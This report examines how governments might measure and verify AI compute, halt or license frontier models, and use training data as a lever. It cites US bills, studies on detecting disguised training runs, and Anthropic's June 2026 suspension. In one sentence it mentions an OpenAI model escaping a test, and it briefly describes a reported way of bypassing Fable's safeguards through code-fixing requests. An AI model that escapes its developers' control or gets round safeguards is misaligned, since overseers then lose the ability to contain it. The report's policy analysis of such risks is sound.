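Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which type of chip a site uses. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 4.5 times as much compute by late 2028 with only 1.7 times as much power. If an inspector confirmed that the example site held 84,000 H100-equivalents, the range would narrow to between 1.2 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, all of it above the American threshold. The authority would still know only what the site could do, since the owner might have spent the whole 90 days answering customers' questions instead of training a model.

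### Billing records and inspections

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer rents, for how long and how the network connects them. The 28-day training run in the earlier example would take about 67 million chip-hours. If the bill showed only 30 million, the developer must have used other chips as well or misreported the run. A bill for 150 million would be harder to interpret, because it could include experiments and failed attempts. However, each company has records only of its own customers, and a developer that owns its chips has no bill to check.

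Inspectors can check which chips a building contains and whether the number matches the register. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines accounts of nuclear material with visits, remote surveillance and satellite images. AI chips are harder to track than uranium because they give off no radiation that border guards could detect. Inspections also take a lot of labour, and inspectors who count chips in March learn little about how they were used in May. For that, they would have to examine logs or question staff. A law can give inspectors a right of entry at home, but abroad they need the host government's consent.

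### Functions built into chips

An H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and data traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a compute meter but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were meant for debugging and the owner's firmware can access them. A more trustworthy meter would need new hardware, such as a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. The taxonomy cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If chip companies started now, these meters would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

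Ansari recommends holding these meters to the IAEA's standard, under which tampering has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The meters would not have to be impossible to break, because a government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip but would find it very expensive to do the same to thousands.

Location checks are much closer to use. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network could detect that a registered chip had left its declared country, but not what the chip was computing. The Chip Security Act, a bill that IFP supports, would require such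 checks to prevent smuggling.

### Telling training from inference

Compute thresholds apply to training, so an authority may need to know whether a busy data centre is training a model or running one. The two are hard to tell apart because they use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic. Reinforcement learning makes this even harder because the model has to produce many answers during training.

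A large training run's power use rises and falls about once a second, because all the chips calculate together, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less. Inference has no such regular pattern because customers' requests arrive irregularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the training pattern in simulated readings from a power meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings per second.

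Each test used five minutes of readings, so an authority that tested a site continuously would run 288 tests a day and get about three false alarms if the site was only running inference. It would need to wait for repeated alarms before accusing anyone. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips.

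The chips' own counters give more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that reads nine standard counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without slowing the chip or seeing any code, weights or data. Kimpson and colleagues report that it identified training with 98.2% accuracy, though accuracy was lower when operators disguised their work. Unlike an outside power meter, this method requires the authority to trust readings from the operator's own machines.

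*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electrical current entering a chip matches the work its owner has declared. The method learns only from recordings of that work and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of hidden training. This suits a reporting system well because the developer's report supplies the claim to test, but somebody must first make reliable recordings of the declared work.

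None of these methods gives a good measure of total compute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only weak limits on estimates of total compute, and that re-running the declared work makes those limits much tighter.

### Confirming a claim without revealing the model

Re-running a developer's work could expose its weights and data, which are very valuable to competitors and spies. Cryptographic hashes partly solve this problem. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

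During training, the developer would save regular snapshots of the model and give the authority only their hashes. Later, the authority would choose a few segments of the run. A computer that both sides trusted would repeat the training from one snapshot to the next and check that the result matched. The inspectors would learn whether it matched without taking the weights away. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related system for customers who pay to have a proprietary model fine-tuned. The system records the calculations at the boundaries between blocks of the model and gives the customer hashes of them. The customer then chooses which parts to check.

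The authority would not have to repeat much of the run. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments and checking a false segment always exposed it, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60). But this tests only the run the developer declared. Ansari rates the approach as requiring R&D because nobody has a provably secure version that works efficiently for frontier training.

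Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. It can also sign a statement about what it ran. A developer could use one to prove that a particular safety test had been run on a model, or that the training data excluded a forbidden dataset, without handing over the model or the data. The H100 has one, but Ansari reports that current versions do not cover work spread across several chips, so they cannot be used for frontier training.

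IFP also describes AI inspectors, trusted AI systems that would examine the confidential records, give an answer such as "the agreement was not breached" and then have their memory wiped. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting model, which is difficult when developers can't always explain why their own models misbehave.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, without relying on a chip that all parties trust. Investigators could later use the records to check the declared work. The method can't find undeclared data centres, so it would have to be used alongside chip registers and satellite images.

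An authority could limit the intrusion by checking sales, power and billing records first, and demanding access to the computation only when those records conflicted with a report. It would then usually not need to see customers' data.

### Test data centres and shared measurements

A government may not need most of this technology to oversee companies on its own territory. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough, since courts can punish false reports. An agreement between rival countries is harder to check. IFP expects that checking one with today's methods would require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Ansari likewise finds that the measures most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

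By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders to speed up the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, would help lead it. The consortium would first give researchers hardware to experiment on. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. That is too much for most university groups, but well below the $139 million estimated earlier for one 10^26 FLOP training run.

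The consortium would also hold a competition and give each team a small cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for roughly 800 H100-equivalents. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, and could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This seems a better test than asking inventors to evaluate their own devices. Finally, the consortium would build a pilot data centre to test whether the successful methods work together on real AI workloads at an acceptable cost.

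The main weakness of the power studies is their lack of data from large clusters. Companies have few reasons to publish detailed power readings alongside a description of what their chips were doing. Public computing centres that train open models have less to keep secret and could publish both, which would help fill this gap and let researchers compare methods on the same data.

### What the data centre bills would disclose

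Members of Congress have proposed disclosure rules for data centres, mostly because of worries about electricity bills, water and noise. Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October 2026. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that operators would have to disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, what costs might fall on other utility customers, and whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. The Energy Information Administration would publish the information, and companies that withheld it or misled the agency could be fined up to $1 million a day.

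Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in June. It would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whereas a 2024 version made reporting voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Its penalties are weaker than those in Vindman's bill. The EPA could fine an operator only if a report was more than six months late, and the bill doesn't specify the size of the fine.

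The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), calls for several figures that would improve the power estimate above, including electricity use and capacity, the ratio of total power to IT power, and performance per watt. With those, an analyst would no longer have to guess the cooling overhead and could make a much better guess about the chips. The EPA would also have to require enough detail to verify the reports. But it could not publish confidential business information, and companies might claim that performance per watt is confidential.

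Neither bill would require operators to report their chip counts, training runs or safety test results. Vindman's bill would identify a site's owners, but they are often not the ones developing AI there. Anthropic, for example, rents Colossus 1. Yearly environmental reports would also arrive too late to warn of a 28-day training run. The 50-megawatt limit would at least cover most sites of interest, since a data centre of that size could complete about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days on the central assumptions above.

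Congress has made more progress on how to measure data centres. In June the House science committee voted 34 to 1 for a bill that would standardise federal studies of their energy and water use (Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*). The two disclosure bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control the House, and Barragán sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received her bill.

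## Imposing conditions, refusals and halts

An authority may discover in time that a developer is training a dangerous model but have no power to stop it. The powers under discussion range from requiring a developer to publish its test results to banning new data centres. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Response | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
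| Publication | The developer | Its own tests | At release |
| Outside audit | An auditor, whom the developer usually pays | Internal records, staff and systems | Once or twice a year |
| Conditions on training or use | A regulator or court | Audits and incident reports | Weeks or months |
| Delay or refusal of release | A regulator, minister or court | Tests of the finished model | Hours in an emergency, otherwise a month or more |
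| Licence to train | A regulator | The developer's plans and earlier models | Before the run starts |
| Cap on compute | A legislature or a treaty | Total operations | Fixed in advance |
| Limit on building data centres | A local council or legislature | Power, water and land use, or worries about AI in general | Months to impose, years to take full effect |

Developers can obey a publication rule while revealing very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's transparency act by describing its precautions cursorily. The state has no realistic way to demand more.

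An audit gives an outsider access to the company's records, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but Bullock expects them to compete by causing their customers the least trouble, because the state can't supervise them closely. A federal agency that could write detailed rules and revoke auditors' licences should do better. Bullock was writing about the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

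### Acceptable risk in the FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single very harmful incident. The thresholds are the same as in California's act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

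- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the bill, a model that carries a catastrophic risk can still be acceptable if the risk is mitigated enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. This cost-benefit test does not require the people at risk to agree or to share in the benefits. If Congress passed the bill, elected representatives would have chosen the test, which goes some way towards the collective consent that Häggström wants, though private assessors would apply it.

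The model in the earlier threshold example is just above the bill's compute threshold. Suppose its developer is in the bill's top tier and the model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year. The probabilities below are invented, and the table uses an assumed value of $10 million per life to put deaths and money on one scale.

| Possible incident | Chance in a year | Expected harm in a year | Do the benefits outweigh it? |
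|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack doing $20 billion in damage | 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | Yes |
| Engineered disease killing 1 million people | 1 in 10,000 | 100 deaths, or $1 billion | Yes |
| Engineered disease killing 1 million people | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 deaths, or $10 billion | No |

The two disease rows differ only in a probability that nobody can currently estimate to within a factor of ten, so an honest developer and an honest assessor could reach opposite answers. The result also depends on the value assigned to a life. At $4 million instead of $10 million, the model in the last row would pass. Häggström's example of a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to $80 billion in expected harm at $10 million per life, so a sufficiently profitable model could pass even with that risk.

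The text also leaves open how likely a risk must be to count as "material", over what period to add up harms and benefits, and whether a company's own profits are a benefit. Because the threshold applies to each incident, twenty separate criminal attacks using the model that each did $100 million in damage would not reach it, even though the total would be $2 billion.

Public availability is also likely to cause disputes. The bill excludes information that people can find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. That seems right for a law meant to cover the whole industry, since otherwise each company could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But it also means that halting one model may achieve little if a competitor's equally capable model remains on sale.

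### What happens when an assessor objects

The bill provides for two kinds of outside review. In one, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. A developer with a weak framework could pass this audit easily, although the under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

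The very largest developers must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which assesses whether their precautions meet the cost-benefit test. It reports at least every six months, including on models that the developer uses only internally. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, the organization has another seven to judge whether it is adequate, and the government receives the result by day 30. The developer must also publish the report with sensitive parts removed.

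If the assessor still thinks the precautions are inadequate on day 30, the developer may be able to proceed anyway. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file reports, but no specific fine for rejecting a recommended correction. Bullock found the same gap in the June draft. The under secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close the gap, though the phrase could refer to corrections made by the assessor.

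An assessor that approves dangerous models can lose its licence. Injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct, and only over death or serious physical injury. Its honesty therefore depends mainly on the threat of losing its licence, and so on how willing the government is to revoke it.

When an assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. If the request came on day 10 and the ruling on day 40, the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only if there is a new finding.

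These orders would give the government some control over compute without a general power to allocate chips. An order binds anyone who knows about it and works with the developer on the forbidden activity, which would probably include a cloud company that kept supplying chips for a suspended run. Breaking an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years. Renting 100,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs $4.8 million a day, which is about half that maximum fine but nearly five times the bill's usual maximum of $1 million a day.

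The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Any catastrophic risk that a model carries today is arguably "present", so the secretary could try to suspend even a model that passes the cost-benefit test, though a court would probably expect the risk to be more urgent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that officials would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. A model's escape from a test, like that of OpenAI's model in July, would probably count as a loss of control. The developer would have to report the escape within 72 hours even if it had hurt nobody, but the secretary could halt the model only after finding that it might contribute to a catastrophe.

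### The halt of June 2026

The US government has already halted two models without a law of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company by letter on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

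The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen only minor results from this method and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release, because no developer can make safeguards that nobody can bypass. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

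The order worked quickly, so the US government can clearly stop a commercial model when it wants to. It is much harder to judge whether the government had good reason, because most of what is public about the evidence comes from the company it acted against. Bullock calls the order a de facto licensing regime and objects that export controls gave Anthropic no due process. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give written reasons, offer a hearing and notify Congress within three days. It would also bar officials from using any other route to halt a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the government might still be able to use export controls if it gave a different national-security reason.

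### Rival American designs

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed the order that lets developers volunteer their models for early government review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents this as an alternative to "overly burdensome regulation". Officials will use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The administration cut the review window from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 days after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

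Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers that refused to take part would be barred from releasing their models and fined at least $1 million a day if they released them anyway. Release would not depend on a good test result. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

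In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would let the government block a release. Quartz reported that the proposal covers models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. An independent evaluator would review each developer's tests for four dangers: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue, so they would hurt a large company more than the FRONTIER Act's fixed fines would. Under OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

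By October Anthropic was circulating a bill in Congress that was weaker than its June proposal. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court requirement would protect companies from orders like the one in June, but a dangerous model could stay in use while officials prepared their case. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would take effect before going to court.

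| Design | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Nobody, under this order | None | In force |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Refusal to take part in testing | Senate bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | House bill, not law |
| Anthropic's June framework | The government | Catastrophic risk found in testing | Company proposal |
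| Anthropic's October bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Draft under revision |

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the data centre disclosure bills, they will all lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will hold both chambers from that month, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

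### Licences, caps and a pause button

All these designs concentrate on models that already exist. With a licence to train, a regulator would decide before the run began, based only on the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register and pay a fee before developing a frontier model, but the bill gives the government no power to refuse a complete registration. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, about 0.2% of the rent in the example above.

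A compute cap avoids case-by-case judgement by forbidding all training above a fixed total. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a training limit of 10^27 FLOP and a limit on how fast anyone may run a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to be lethal by default, published a draft treaty in November 2025 with a much lower cap of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would also require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could hardly break the cap on an unmonitored cluster of that size.

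The example model would need about a hundred times more compute than the treaty's cap allows. Ordinary companies could still train small models, but nobody could legally repeat the frontier runs of the past few years. The cap would also weaken as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model within a 10^24 FLOP cap after about six and a half years. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. That restriction would be much harder to enforce, because researchers can work on ideas without a data centre.

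A pause button would be a standing ability to stop large training runs everywhere at short notice. PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed building one from controls on the chip supply chain. OpenAI can already stop one of its own jobs within 35 seconds, so the engineering inside a single company is manageable. Governments would also have to agree on who may give the order, what evidence justifies it and what would end the pause, and they would need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

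Timing the restart after a pause would be difficult. If chip factories kept working and the world's AI compute continued to triple each year, a six-month pause would end with about 1.7 times as much compute as at the start. Developers could then immediately train larger models, which would cancel some of the delay. Supporters can reply that six months of safety research may be worth more than the delay lost this way. A longer pause would probably also need limits on making or installing chips.

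### Stopping data centre construction

Local governments can already refuse a data centre, and residents often press them to do so. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project called Project Blue, but the developer continued with it outside the city limits. Of all the responses here, such votes come closest to a direct decision by the people affected. But a site affects residents mainly through its noise, water use and electricity demand, and a council that refuses a building has no say over the model that the developer trains elsewhere.

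In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up. A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid by moving than a local one, because the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. Developers would still look abroad, where they would need power, land and the host government's permission. If they built there, American officials might have less access to the sites than they do now.

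Developers could also keep expanding for some time inside existing buildings. The five leading developers used at most about half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could at least double their share by outbidding other users, even if no more chips came into service. Installing newer chips in existing buildings would add to this, since Epoch AI expects compute per megawatt at Google's Omaha site to rise about 2.6-fold by late 2028. Together, these gains could multiply the leaders' compute at least fivefold. But OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 alone, so a lasting moratorium would still slow the industry considerably.

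A national ban therefore affects the pace of AI as well as its location, but it is a crude safety measure. It would block new data centres for both medical research and frontier training, while still allowing a reckless training run in an existing one. Lawmakers who want to protect neighbours have more precise options. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, the House passed a bill under which state regulators would consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need.

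### Foreign developers and open models

All these measures are weaker if a developer the law does not cover can soon offer the same capabilities. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make this problem worse because no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated in December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

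A provisional and a final order under the FRONTIER Act could together keep a model off the market for 135 days (about four and a half months). If downloadable models lag by three months, people could get a comparable one before the orders expired. The delay might still be useful, because the lag is longer for some dangerous skills. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws before the same hacking ability became freely available. A refusal meant to be permanent would need foreign cooperation or some control over foreign developers' chips.

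Some evidence suggests that limiting chips can slow such developers. In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to many Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A model three months behind at its release would be nine months behind after six months and fifteen months behind after a year. If every open-weight developer were similarly delayed, American regulators could hold back a dangerous model for much longer before an equivalent became public.

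This is a forecast about one company, and the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate the damage. Moonshot could also find other chips or train more efficiently, and a rival might release a better open model first. Slower releases wouldn't make Moonshot's models safer. To improve safety too, governments could offer foreign developers continued access to chips on condition that they accept the same tests as American companies.

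## Using training data as a lever

Conditions on chips can work because a developer needs the hardware for as long as it trains or runs a model. It needs access to a dataset only once, because it can keep a copy. A public authority could still attach conditions to some kinds of data, but it is probably too late to do this for most of the text used to train today's language models.

### Why data is harder to control than chips

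The example model from the threshold calculations trains on 40 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 160 terabytes of text, which fits on six large hard drives. Six drives use about as much power as a light bulb, so an authority can't find them from their electricity use or cooling equipment, as it can with a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Data is also non-rival, which means that one party's use does not prevent another's. In *The Economics of Data With David Deming* (2022), an interview by the think tank ITIF, the economist contrasts data with a bulldozer, which only one person can use at a time. Chips are rival in the same way.

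The leading developers already hold the most important collection of training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* calls it an "open secret" that they all rely on essentially the same public data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives the crawling period as roughly 2018 to August 2025. If a new law closed the web to AI crawlers, OpenAI would still have the data it has already collected, and the law would mainly hurt newcomers who have no such collection.

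Developers can also produce some of the training data they lack. OpenAI used its earlier models to generate data for GPT-5.2, partly for subjects and languages where specialised material was scarce. The extreme case, as Kasy points out, is a game such as chess or Go, where a program can play against itself and produce as many games as its owner's computing power allows. This works because the rules determine who won. A program can also check many answers in mathematics and coding, but generating more text cannot show whether a new drug works.

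### Where data still gives leverage

A developer still depends on others for data that it neither has in its archive nor can generate, such as recent data. An archive from 2025 contains nothing about the software or events of 2026. Anthropic was still crawling the web in July 2026, the month it released Claude Opus 5, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model.

Private data, such as medical records and company documents, is harder to replace. Kasy thinks that outside language modelling, data is often scarcer than compute. In genomics, he argues, so many genes interact that finding reliable patterns would take data from more people than are alive. A hospital system with genetic and medical records therefore has data that a developer can't replace by buying more chips.

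Developers also need people to supply expert data. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work for GPT-5.2. Finally, the owner of legally protected data has a claim in court even when the developer already has a copy.

These kinds of data make up a small part of a training run but can matter a good deal for risk. Goemans and colleagues note that specialised data can be worth as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. Keeping one hazardous biological dataset private might therefore do more for safety than restricting access to millions of ordinary websites.

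### Why individual consent fails

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, often lets individuals withhold data about themselves or have it deleted. Draft guidelines from July 2026 confirm that the regulation also applies to web scraping for generative AI, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's newsletter, *Neural Network* (2026). Kasy compares these individual rights to property rights and argues that they cannot control what AI does, because a model learns patterns across many people.

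His example is a health insurer that wants to predict a disease from publicly available facts about its customers. Customers would be foolish to reveal that they have the disease if the insurer could use the answer against them. The insurer therefore collects the answers under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can infer about a single person from the results. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one person's record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

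$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The smaller ε is, the less any one record can affect the result, and the stronger the protection. Such a procedure needs some randomness. In a simple version, each customer secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the customer tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People with the disease say "yes" 75% of the time and healthy people 25% of the time, so nobody can be sure from a single "yes" that a customer has the disease. One person's true condition changes the chance of any answer by at most a factor of three, which makes ε about 1.1.

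The insurer can still learn the pattern. It knows that random answers alone would produce 25% "yes", so it subtracts 25 points from the observed share and doubles the result. The figures below are invented, and the margins of error use 95% confidence.

| | Customers with a visible feature | Customers without it |
|---|---|---|
| True share with the disease | 30% | 2% |
| Expected share answering "yes" | 40% | 26% |
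| Insurer's estimate from 10,000 answers | 30%, give or take 2 points | 2%, give or take 2 points |
| Insurer's estimate from 500 answers | 30%, give or take 9 points | 2%, give or take 8 points |

The insurer can now refuse to insure everyone who has the feature, including people who never took part. One customer refusing to answer would have made no noticeable difference. Even if 95% of customers had refused, leaving 500 answers in each group, the insurer could still have told the groups apart, provided that those who answered were typical. Economists call this a data externality, because the data some people share affects others who had no part in the exchange.

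Privacy protection can make people worse off as a group. In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, Kasy imagines job applicants who keep quiet about plans to have children because employers would reject them. Differential privacy makes it safe for each applicant to answer, but once enough of them do, an employer can predict which applicants will have children and reject them. Kasy compares this to subsidising carbon emissions to compensate people for climate change.

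Paying people for their data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) describe two users whose information is almost perfectly correlated. A platform that buys one user's data learns nearly everything about the other, who then has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. This is true of both users, so the platform gets both users' data for about zero, however much they value their privacy. *How Good Are Privacy Guarantees?* models users' decisions to share data and finds that they can end up worse off as pooled data becomes more valuable to them.

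Requiring consent to train on people's data does just as little to protect them from the risks of frontier models. A novelist who keeps her books out of a training run faces the same danger from the model as one who sold a licence.

### The case for deciding together

Data externalities can also be beneficial. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar criticises privacy law for neglecting both the social harms of data and its benefits, such as fewer car accidents and better medical treatment. A general right to refuse would be a poor solution, because one person's refusal can prevent a discovery that would have helped someone else.

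Viljoen (2021) illustrates this in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* with two imaginary organisations that record every household's water use. Watercorp is a company that might sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg is a city's public water authority, which wants to share water fairly during droughts. One resident, Cate, objects to Waterorg's plan because it may lead to limits on her water use. Removing her household's data would not help her, because Waterorg can learn the same habits from similar households. If many residents removed their data, Waterorg might plan badly, and the poorest and driest districts would suffer most.

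Under individual rights, both organisations would be acting legitimately if they obtained consent or paid a fair price. Viljoen thinks this misses the important difference, which is that residents can influence Waterorg's purposes through democratic institutions but have no such power over Watercorp, even if they can leave or be paid. On this view, Waterorg could even make collection compulsory, as long as its institutions properly represented both Cate and the people who need the water plan.

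The approach is easiest to apply where the affected group is clear. Kasy suggests making decisions case by case, for instance among a school district's residents or a gig platform's workers, through panels chosen by lot that can set binding limits on data collection and use. This scheme fits frontier models badly because their data comes from much of the online world, while the people at risk include many who have never written anything online. For those models, a legislature that represents everyone in its territory seems better suited to decide than an assembly of people whose data the developer used.

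Lawmakers and data owners have several instruments to choose from, and most were not designed with catastrophic risk in mind.

| Instrument | Who decides | What it can achieve | Public say over risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lawmakers set the duty | Information about sources | Indirect at best |
| Copyright claims | Owners and courts | Payment, or an end to some uses | None |
| Collective licences | Owners' representatives | Payment, possibly with conditions | Only if the conditions concern risk |
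| Withdrawal | People who produce the data | Less or poorer data | Bargaining power for some groups |
| Public data trusts | Public trustees | Conditions on access and use | Yes, for data the trust controls |
| Required screening | Lawmakers or a regulator | Removal of dangerous material | Direct |

### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training data for every general-purpose model on the European market, including free and open-source ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says this should help copyright owners and others enforce their rights. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of domains by the amount of text scraped from them. They can describe private datasets in general terms and don't have to reveal how they mixed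 their sources. The Commission's AI Office can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not check whether a developer used a particular work.

Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in January 2026. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* in Tech Policy Press. Enforcement began on August 2, and by December the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin listed 80 summaries in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. DeepSeek and ByteDance now have summaries in the tracker, but Moonshot does not appear there at all.

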